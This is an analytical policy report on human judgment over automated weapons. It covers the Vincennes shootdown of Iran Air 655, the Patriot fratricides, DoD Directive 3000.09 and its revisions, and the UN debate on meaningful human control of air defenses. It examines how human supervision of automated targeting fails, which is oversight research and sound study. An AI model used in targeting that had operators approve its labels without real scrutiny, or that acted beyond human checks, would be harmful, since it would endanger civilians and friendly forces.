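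Some of those memories formed after the shootdown. Several sailors were sure that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet when the ship fired, and one said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. But Aegis recorded that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell.

### What Aegis called the airliner

Accounts differ on whether Aegis identified the aircraft correctly. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1988) said that the system "failed to make the right decision" on its first live test. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew did not recognize the information. Montgomery (2019), a Navy commander, also writes in the Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine* that the system correctly classified the track from its IFF reply.

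Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of Fogarty's findings that nobody had ever promoted Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that this was still "a matter for human judgment". Aegis had the aircraft's position, speed, rising altitude and Mode III code. These all fitted an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also replied in Mode III and sometimes followed civil air routes. The ship's radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian, though a person could have concluded that from the data.

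Operators, not Aegis, labeled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" and identified it as an "F-14" fighter. The released report's timeline attributes the first label to an operator, but some doubt remains because the report does not say whether the crew had switched on automatic identification.

The claim that Aegis showed a fighter is partly true, because the large screen displayed "F-14" beside the track once a sailor had typed the tag. General George Crist, who headed CENTCOM, wrote that entering the tag into the system created "a positive, authoritative identification". The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that Rogers believed the aircraft was a fighter because of information from the system. He could have said this honestly no matter who had entered the information. The radar fault in that headline does not explain the misidentification,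 since Fogarty's analysts found that Aegis worked exceptionally well that day.

The timing of the news probably helped both versions survive. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty's findings contradicted him on each point. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* describes how blame moved from Aegis to its operators when those findings leaked in August. Writers who rely on the July reports will tend to fault the computer, while those who rely on the August reports may credit it with an identification it never made.

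### Would trusting the machine have saved the airliner?

Montgomery argues that more trust in the automated system might have prevented the shootdown. She thinks policymakers overrate human judgment and overestimate how much time a crew will have, so she concludes that sailors need to trust autonomous systems more. Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of bias against automation, and other writers call it "under-trust". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if his only information had come from Aegis.

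"Under-trust" is a poor fit because it suggests that someone looked at the data and discounted it, and Rogers's chief air-defense adviser didn't look. The altitude was on a readout directly in front of him, but he passed on the coordinator's shouted reports without checking it. He testified that data meant nothing to him in those moments "because I reacted to people" whom he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers had his attention and his display on the gunboats, and the large screen could not show altitude.

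Letting a machine decide whether to fire is a bigger step than reading its display. The Navy would have had to specify what counts as hostile, and Flight 655 met several plausible criteria: it was closing on the ship, had come from an airfield that fighters used, and had not answered repeated warnings. An automatic mode that accepted the F-14 label the crew had typed in could have fired even while recording the altitude correctly.

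Crowe doubted that correct information would have changed the outcome. He argued that the track would still have been assumed hostile without the F-14 report, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view fits Rogers's behavior better. Rogers had already held fire once because a piece of evidence was missing, so he might well have waited again if someone had told him the aircraft was climbing.

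The frigate USS Sides, which was 18 miles away and did not have Aegis, is often cited as the counterexample. Montgomery says that it correctly identified a civilian flight, but the Navy's record is more mixed. Some of the crew took the track for an airliner carrying pilgrims to Mecca, though the officer they say they told did not remember hearing it. The captain judged the aircraft harmless partly because it would pass clear of his ship and partly because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. He was right not to fire, but he seems to have reasoned that even a fighter would be little threat, and his ship, unlike the Vincennes, was not in a gun battle.

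The investigation therefore makes a good case for showing measurements to the person who decides, but a much weaker one for letting a machine decide. Crowe recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Bode and Watts report that a seven-year research program led to changes in the Aegis displays.

### How the label gained authority

The 1988 Los Angeles Times commentary also warned that in future missile defenses, computers would present their judgments to a man in the loop "camouflaged as recommendations or analyzed information." The reverse happened on the Vincennes, where a sailor's guess appeared on the screen in the same form as the system's measurements.

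The guess was treated as more certain as it was passed along. It began as "possible F-14" from one man reading one indicator. After the label appeared on the screen, the adviser reported an Iranian F-14 to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from another ship and had no live data link to check the report. Fogarty lists Less's confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing to the engagement. This is the best evidence in the record that trust in the computer kept a wrong label from being questioned, but it concerns an officer who couldn't see the computer's data. Testimony from inside the Vincennes suggests that trust between shipmates mattered more there.

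Contrary evidence had little effect on the crew's identification of the airliner as a fighter because they could explain it away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the officer coordinating air defense accepted the military Mode II reading as valid even though Aegis showed a civilian reply, because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both. From then on, the airliner's real civilian code was consistent with the crew's belief that it was a fighter.

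Crews also had a statistical reason to expect military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights a week passed through a single regional control center. Crews presumably challenged only aircraft that already looked suspicious, and so learned that an aircraft they challenged was almost never an airliner. The captain of the Sides later complained of daily intelligence messages that predicted the worst. In an interview that Montgomery quotes, he said that an officer who read those messages and never went on deck could become "quite paranoid about threats that didn't exist".

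### Who answered for it

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist nevertheless sent the air-defense adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the adviser as Commander Lustig. Crowe advised against the letter, and the secretary of defense told Crist to withdraw it. Crowe put the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The United States told the International Court of Justice that the shootdown was incidental to a lawful use of force. Montgomery contrasts this with the view of the legal scholar David Linnan, who called the shootdown "mistaken self-defense" and held that the mistake did not excuse it.

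Officials decided that each officer had acted reasonably on what others told him, which left nobody accountable for the label itself. In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew attributes part of the problem to the command system. He compares Rogers to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for handling the symbols. Hew argues that a system can undermine a commander's standing as a moral agent if it keeps him from finding out whether its information is true. The argument fits Admiral Less better than Rogers, who had the true altitude available a few feet away.

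Others focus on the people who built the system. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four case studies in how software development choices contribute to military failures. The ship's large screen didn't show altitudes and its IFF readout didn't follow its target, and both facts support that view. Bode and Watts add that "human error" is a convenient finding because it spares the automation from scrutiny.

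### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program marks a vehicle as a probable missile launcher, an analyst adds it to a list, and an officer approves the list. The word "probable" can disappear on the way, as "possible" did on the Vincennes. The officer then approves a label, perhaps without knowing any of the evidence for it. This can happen whether a sailor or a machine-learning classifier produced the label, so in this respect the precedent applies directly to AI targeting.

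An AI system that recommends targets would also face ambiguous contacts. Flight 655 gave few signals that could have proved it harmless, and the crew treated its silence as a sign of hostility, though the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the distress frequency. A targeting program can make the same mistake if its designers treat missing data as suspicious. It can also reproduce a crew's expectations. Only two of that month's 150 challenges were to airliners, so a classifier trained on them might have learned to label nearly every contact as military.

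The setting also mattered. Rochlin's *Iran Air 655* describes a ship designed and trained for the open ocean but working in the confined Gulf, and Fogarty made the same point about the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft. A learned system faces a similar problem, distribution shift, when it moves to a new theater. The time pressure on the Vincennes is relevant only to urgent uses. If a staff planning the next day's strikes approved a bad target, the Vincennes crew's seven minutes would not excuse the mistake and would do little to explain it.

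The comparison is weakest in its most common use, as evidence that people defer to a machine's recommendation. Aegis did not recommend an identity for the airliner, through machine learning or any other method. A person made the initial error, and others passed it on. This case therefore can't show whether officers defer to an algorithm's advice, which has to be tested in experiments.

The remedy may not carry over either. Checking the altitude would have exposed the false report of a descent, because the measurement was separate from the label and easy to read. A learned system may combine hundreds of inputs into one score, with no single number that could show the score is wrong. A reviewer who sees only that score is in Less's position, while one who can open the original image or intercept has something like the adviser's readout, although using it means redoing part of the analysis.

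The Vincennes case can support requiring targeting software to show who or what assigned a label, when, and which data conflict with it. It also justifies doubting any safeguard that consists only of an officer's approval. It doesn't show that AI would have spared Flight 655. That would depend on whether a classifier could tell an airliner from a fighter when both might use the same transponder mode and air route, and the Vincennes tapes contain no test of that.

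## What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires of human judgment

Two officers agreed to fire on Flight 655, and neither caught the wrong label. DoD Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, still relies on human judgment, but it adds requirements for the weapon's design, the crew's training and testing before use. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal rule, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

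### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, regardless of whether the software follows written rules or learned from data. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only what an operator has already selected. It may do nearly everything else itself, such as finding, tracking and ranking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator and timing the shot.

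The directive's glossary defines operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Patriot in automatic mode belongs to this type. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group ARI, similarly argues that Patriot and Aegis have had lethal autonomy for decades, though people often debate it as a future prospect. Summaries of the directive often treat supervised weapons as a halfway category. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), for example, contrasts them with autonomous weapons.

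An operator can select a group instead of a single target. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A class or type of target doesn't count, so an officer who sends a weapon against any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon.

The directive still counts a missile that finds its target with its own seeker after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected target is where the seeker looks. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the seeker homed on the jet instead of the selected target. The battery was in automatic mode, but the seeker could have made the same mistake if a person had ordered the launch.

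### What every covered weapon must meet

The directive requires that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate", but its other requirements are more concrete.

One requirement is that the interface show a trained operator which actions the system will take and which it leaves to the operator. The display must also report the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, a console that met this standard would have shown the tactical director that bringing the launchers to ready meant firing. The standard would have helped less on the Vincennes, where the large screen showed "F-14" with no sign that a sailor had typed it. The interface rules don't require a display to show where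 a label came from. The closest provision calls for data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. A program office could apply that provision to labels but doesn't clearly have to.

Each service must certify that its operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon lawfully. It must also periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. The directive sets no minimum training hours or passing score.

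The directive requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, and testers must look for unanticipated behavior. Later changes to the system require further tests to confirm that its safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering changes that machine learning produces. For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software on new data.

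The termination rule requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. The rule would apply to a munition that drifts out of its zone or searches for too long. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot missile promptly hit the track it was fired at, in the expected place.

The directive calls that kind of error an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Reducing such engagements is one of its stated purposes. The possible causes it lists include human error, confusing interaction between people and machines, jamming, and unforeseen situations. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reaching an acceptable level of risk while still doing the mission, not "never engaging targets". The Air Force came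 close to that extreme after the second 2003 shootdown, when it took away Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own.

### Senior review, and why air defense mostly avoids it

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

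At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. By the second, the services must have shown that the interface, doctrine and training work, and they must have a plan for monitoring changes in the weapon's environment, data and use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need, but the directive's other requirements still apply. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

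The directive addresses air defense through an exemption from senior review. The exemption applies to operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel" targets in local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed installations, or on ships, aircraft or vehicles with people aboard. It names no weapons, but Breaking Defense (2023) gives Patriot and Aegis as the obvious examples. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review.

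If the directive had existed in 2003, it would not have required senior review of how Patriot was used in either shootdown. The battery that shot down the Tornado was apparently in semi-automatic mode. According to Hawley, the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, a use the directive exempts.

Speed is a poor argument for this exemption because, although a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, the reviews take place long before. A better argument is that senior officials can save their attention for newer designs, since these weapons are familiar, people supervise them, and the ordinary rules for buying and testing weapons still apply. Patriot's history weakens this argument too. Ordinary operational tests revealed its classification errors before the war, but the warning never reached the crews' training or tactics.

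The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, and regional commanders need approval to go beyond that use. Leaving Patriot in automatic mode against single aircraft on a quiet day would not clearly qualify. The word "materiel" offers less protection than it seems to, because enemy tanks usually have people inside them, as Breaking Defense points out, and so do fighter jets.

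### Did the accidents shape the text?

The directive mentions no accident, and its best documented link to the Patriot shootdowns is Paul Scharre. According to the biography printed with Hawley's 2017 report, Scharre played a leading role in Pentagon policy on autonomous systems between 2008 and 2013, when the department wrote the directive's first version. He later used the shootdowns as a central example and thanked Hawley for comments on his own 2016 report. He probably knew about the shootdowns in 2012, but the acknowledgment came four years later, and neither document connects a clause of the directive to an accident.

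The exemption mentions saturation attacks on installations and ships, so its drafters must have had air and missile defenses in mind. The rules on interfaces and training resemble the lessons of Patriot in 2003, but the drafters could have arrived at them without studying Patriot. By 2012 such rules were also standard advice from research on people and automation, which Hawley had summarized for the Army twenty years earlier.

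### What changed in 2023

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, but its core did not change. The 2012 definition, which FAS (2012) quotes, was almost the same but referred to "a human operator". The new version dropped "human", but its glossary defines an operator as "a person".

Most of the added length is procedure. The new version gives officials a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review and a permanent working group to advise them. The department also added the AI ethical principles it had adopted in 2020. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without specifying whom to ask for one. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and noted that department rules required some action on the directive after ten years.

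The 2023 text also widened the exemptions. One now covers supervised weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in that clause, because a robot in enemy territory could treat almost any shot as self-defense. Another addition extends the air-defense exemption to networks in which the weapon is not at the installation it protects. This addition concerns the distance between the weapon and what it defends. Breaking Defense went further than the text in taking it to mean that the human supervisor could now be elsewhere and that the weapon could still fire if the link failed. A weapon whose operator can no longer intervene doesn't fit the definition of operator-supervised very well. However, the directive doesn't specify what such a weapon should do when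 the link drops, which is a serious omission for a networked defense.

It is hard to know how much difference senior review has made. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no program had met the conditions or officials had waived the review. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that by 2023 the department was declining to comment on specific weapons. She called the directive "not a policy of self-restraint", and Horowitz agreed that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

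### "Appropriate" judgment and a warm body

Officials deliberately left the word "appropriate" flexible. A 2018 US government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, rejects a "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". It argues that the right level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A strict rule that a person must approve each Patriot shot would need an exception for mass missile attacks, which are much of what Patriot is meant to defend against.

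The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can exercise the "judgment" the directive requires by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The commander doesn't have to control the weapon manually, and it may then pick its own targets. Many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", but neither term has an agreed definition.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot and similar systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a legal requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these weapons, because officials confidently declared that they met it even when human control meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

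The newer standard is open to the same treatment. In a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate judgment at every stage of an engagement, which would help. But Deveraux also argues that people always control these weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. If that kind of control is enough to meet the standard, it is hard to imagine a weapon that would fail, even one with no operator present.

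As written, the directive improves on positive human control, because an operator's mere presence would not satisfy its requirements for trained operators, understandable displays and realistic tests. But its checks are weak for exempt weapons. The service that wants to field such a weapon also certifies its crews, and nobody at the level of the senior review has to verify the result. Hawley's complaint therefore applies most strongly to air defense, the field that prompted it.

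He also doubts that training could fully solve the problem. He writes that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably is often "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, the definition of an operator-supervised weapon is too generous, because a weapon qualifies if its design lets an operator intervene, regardless of how often a real crew would do so in time.

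### Three systems put through the definitions

The table covers Patriot in automatic mode, a munition with a learned target-recognition system, and a language model that helps a headquarters choose targets. The munition and the language model each have more than one row because their status under the directive depends on how people use them.

| System and use | Category under the directive | Senior review |
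|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode against a missile volley | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Exempt |
| Munition that follows one vehicle an operator chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt |
| Munition sent to attack any tank of one model in an area | Autonomous weapon | Required before development and before fielding, unless waived |
| Language model that drafts a target list for an officer | Outside the directive if it is separate from a weapon system | None |
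| Language model whose choice launches a weapon with no further human decision | Part of an autonomous weapon | Required unless an exemption applies |

The same munition can be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and the difference may be a software setting or a line of doctrine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to strike, which makes them semi-autonomous in practice. The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if the Pentagon doesn't intend it to act autonomously in any mode, even though its hardware might be capable of doing so.

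A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, targets or environment "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Retraining a learned classifier on pictures from a new region could change how the munition behaves without changing its code, and the directive gives no test for deciding when such a change is substantial.

The clearest gap in the directive concerns language models that draft target lists. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", along with cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and mines. Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out and ranking them. The interface and testing rules apply to software that does this inside a Patriot cabin, but probably not to a model that does the same work on a laptop in a headquarters, although the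 officer using it may know even less about the target than the Patriot crew does. The boundary is arguable because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from a separate Pentagon dictionary.

Although the directive doesn't cover the model, the officer must still follow the law of war, and Congress has separately ordered the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing its AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. Only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major, so a powerful model used by a small targeting staff could also fall outside those assessments.

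### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that required an update to the directive by September 3 and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change, or whether the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" should stay.

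Much of the memorandum deals with suppliers. Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, attributed this to the department's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic sued. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March, but an appeals court denied the company's motion for a stay in April, which undid the injunction.

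A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He argued that the United States could lose its bases in an allied country if an accident happened there, which would give adversaries a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon's sensors or software. His first question was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from autonomous weapons and from AI decision-support recommendations. This question goes beyond the scope of the 2023 directive, which doesn't cover most decision-support systems.

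Horowitz was calmer, telling Breaking Defense in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity here than change" once one looked past the rhetoric, and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. He helped write the previous administration's policies, so he has no obvious motive to flatter their replacement. The text gives him some support, since it repeatedly calls for testing and control. But Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Officials with that priority could keep every heading in the directive and still weaken the requirements under it. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul.

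Outside analysts disagree about how much the definitions need to change. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the decision to strike is moving out of the drone and into the software that commands many drones at once. It proposes to count any "agent" as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it is inside a munition or directs one from elsewhere. The paper aims to help the United States field such software faster, under rules suited to it.

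The proposal would settle whether the directive covers a program that launches weapons by itself. Its effect on a model that drafts a target list is less clear. CSIS writes that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include the model. But CSIS's formal definition covers only agents that need no further human intervention, so it would exclude the model if an officer had to click to approve the list. To address careless approval of AI recommendations, the definition would need to depend on how much the officer can actually check.

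Just Security takes the milder view that the existing definitions need tightening. Its best example is a drone swarm launched against a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. The operator selected a group that no longer exists in that form, and the directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. The article also raises the concern that the text doesn't clearly rule out targets as broad as "any armored vehicle", but the 2023 glossary does so by excluding general classes and types. The article acknowledges that AI agents that plan operations don't clearly fit the current categories, so its "update" could end up fairly close to what CSIS wants.

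### Congress writes its own version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defense bill on June 10 that would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would codify the human-judgment standard and the review process. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop the weapon, that a fail-safe allow manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind each target selection. It would forbid the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Despite these limits, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

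The record-keeping rule would address a problem from 2003, when investigators and experts gave conflicting accounts of what Patriot had detected before the F/A-18 shootdown. The proposed repository for failures and near misses would address another. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. If the Army had collected those reports in one place, the misclassification problem would have been harder to overlook. The manual fail-safe is less promising for air defense, because a crew can't intercept a ballistic missile manually.

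Much of the committee's language follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set two levels of required human judgment, a lower one for weapons whose failure would pose little risk to human life and a higher one for those whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk. That would make "appropriate" more specific. Patriot would presumably fall in the higher level, whereas the directive's exemption gives it less scrutiny from senior officials. For enforcement, the draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

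None of this was settled by early December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the defense bill by its Senate number, S. 4784, and no final compromise with the House had appeared. No revised directive was public either, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. A fiscal year 2024 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress might learn of a new version before the public does.

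Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with the organization that would use these weapons. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027, under a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority, according to the memo.

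## The international dispute over what air defense shows about human control

The American directive exempts supervised air defenses from the senior review that it requires for most other autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts say the international debate has also treated these weapons leniently, because people assume that strict limits keep them under human control. Their study *Meaning-less Human Control* disputes that assumption. It argues that decades of air-defense practice have created an unspoken norm, which no government had to defend in public, that a person may supervise while a machine does the targeting. Diplomats began debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, long after air-defense crews had started working this way. Bode and Watts fear that the existing practice will undercut whatever standard the diplomats write.

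The campaign group Article 36 introduced the standard of "meaningful human control" in 2013. Bode and Watts divide it into three parts: the weapon's technology, the conditions of its use, and the interaction between operator and machine when the weapon selects a target. They consider the interaction decisive because an operator may still be unable to judge a particular shot even if the weapon is carefully designed and its use is strictly limited.

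### A catalogue and five failures

One of the study's two kinds of evidence is Watts and Bode's catalogue of air-defense systems, which covers guns and missiles that protect a ship or base at the last moment, area defenses such as Patriot, and ballistic missile defenses. For each system, the catalogue lists the users, range, targets, upgrades, reaction time, how many targets the system can track at once, and which steps from detection to firing the machine can perform. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made naval gun, reacts in five or six seconds and, according to its manufacturer, "automatically performs the entire process from surveillance and detection to destruction".

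The other evidence is a close study of five failures: Iran Air Flight 655, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Bode and Watts conclude that automation turned operators from controllers into supervisors and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

The study proposes three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses; know enough about the situation around them; and be able to scrutinize the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. Scrutiny takes time, and although the study does not make time to deliberate a separate condition, it blames the speed of these systems for much of the problem. Operators should also be able to abort an attack.

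These conditions explain the Patriot cases well. The crew that shot down the Tornado was not aware of the situation, and in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the tactical director did not understand the system. The conditions explain the Vincennes case less well, because the captain's adviser could have checked the altitude.

The catalogue supports the norm less strongly. It shows what the machines can do, but Watts and Bode acknowledge that they don't know the rules under which crews use them. Some of its sources are marketing material, and Bode and Watts quote a warning that companies exaggerate autonomy when selling weapons and play it down before the United Nations. The catalogue also overstates at least one source. It says the operator of the French Crotale NG missile system has a time-limited veto, but the passage it quotes says only that the operator can override the computer's choice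 of sensor.

The catalogue also doesn't clearly show human control shrinking over time. The Russian AK-630M naval gun, which it lists as reportedly able to work without human supervision, entered service in 1979. A recent upgrade made the Goalkeeper's automatic functions faster but reportedly also let operators track and engage fast boats manually. The US Army and Navy used nearly identical automatic settings in different ways. Many armed forces have clearly accepted automatic fire for a long time, but they don't seem to agree on how much the operator should do.

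### How governments defend automatic fire

The opposing argument is that armed forces have used supervised air defenses lawfully for decades, and that anything slower would let missiles through. The United States comes closest of the governments discussed here to putting this argument in writing, with the exemption in its directive.

Türkiye defended a similar idea in Geneva on September 4, 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text under discussion did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". The delegate added that the text should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia takes the broader position that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the talks must balance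 humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

None of these documents names Patriot or Aegis, or offers their record as proof that supervision works. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by Robert in den Bosch as chair of the UN expert talks, lists the treatment of "existing (defensive) systems" among the controversial points but doesn't identify which states were on which side. Governments may have a reason to avoid the example, because any government that presents Patriot's automatic mode as a model of responsible autonomy also admits that it already owns an autonomous weapon.

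Britain avoided calling its air-defense guns autonomous by defining the term narrowly. In 2011 and again in 2017, the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no air-defense gun can do. A British government spokesperson said in 2013 that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". The Royal Navy was then using the Goalkeeper air-defense gun, which it kept until 2015. A House of Lords committee later urged the government to align its definition with those of other countries.

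Some governments that own such weapons support new rules. The catalogue lists Belgium, Chile, Finland, France, Greece and Portugal as users of Goalkeeper or Crotale NG. All six joined a statement that Brazil read out in August 2026 in support of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists the signatories.

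### What the record can prove

Long use is poor evidence that human control worked. Many armed forces that own these systems have seldom or never fired them in combat, and such firings are rarer still with friendly or civilian aircraft nearby. Even a clean combat record would have to be long to be good evidence. If a system had an independent 10 percent chance of hitting the wrong target each time it fired, it would still get through 30 engagements without a mistake about 4 percent of the time. A clean record may also be weak evidence of the operator's judgment, because the operator had no errors to catch if every missile symbol on the screen was a real missile.

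Bode and Watts have the opposite problem, since all five of their cases are failures. When an operator recognizes that a supposed missile is a returning jet and holds fire, there is usually no public record. The Patriot totals from 2003 also leave out these cases, because they count only the times the crews fired.

To measure human control, investigators would need to know how often the machine was about to cause a wrong engagement and how often a person stopped it. Armed forces could get some of this data from exercises and combat recordings. The closest public evidence, the simulated fratricides in Hawley's postwar test, favors Bode and Watts, but one test of one system can't establish a rate for all air defense systems.

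The Tornado case alone supports their more modest claim, that control has become meaningless "in some situations", because it shows that a person can authorize a shot with almost no means of judging it. The broader claim, that air defense has made human control generally meaningless, would need evidence of how often this happens.

The governments' case is stronger on the need for automatic fire than on human supervision of it. Nobody can examine each target before a gun with a six-second reaction time has to fire. Bode and Watts want their three conditions written into international law as hard limits, but a strict version would seem to forbid automatic fire in the attacks in which armed forces most need it. They don't think the judgment commanders exercise beforehand, when choosing the mode, the area and the type of target, can replace control at the moment of use.

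A compromise rule that allowed automatic fire only against missiles would have permitted both Patriot shootdowns because, on the usual accounts, the crews and computers had misidentified the aircraft as missiles. Such a rule depends on classifying the target correctly, and that classification failed in both cases.

### Air defense in the UN text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024, government experts worked on a "rolling text" that in den Bosch revised between sessions. In September 2025, Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) for 42 states. They called the text "a sufficient basis" for fulfilling the experts' mandate and said they were ready to negotiate from it. A year later, more than 70 states supported using it that way, according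 to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

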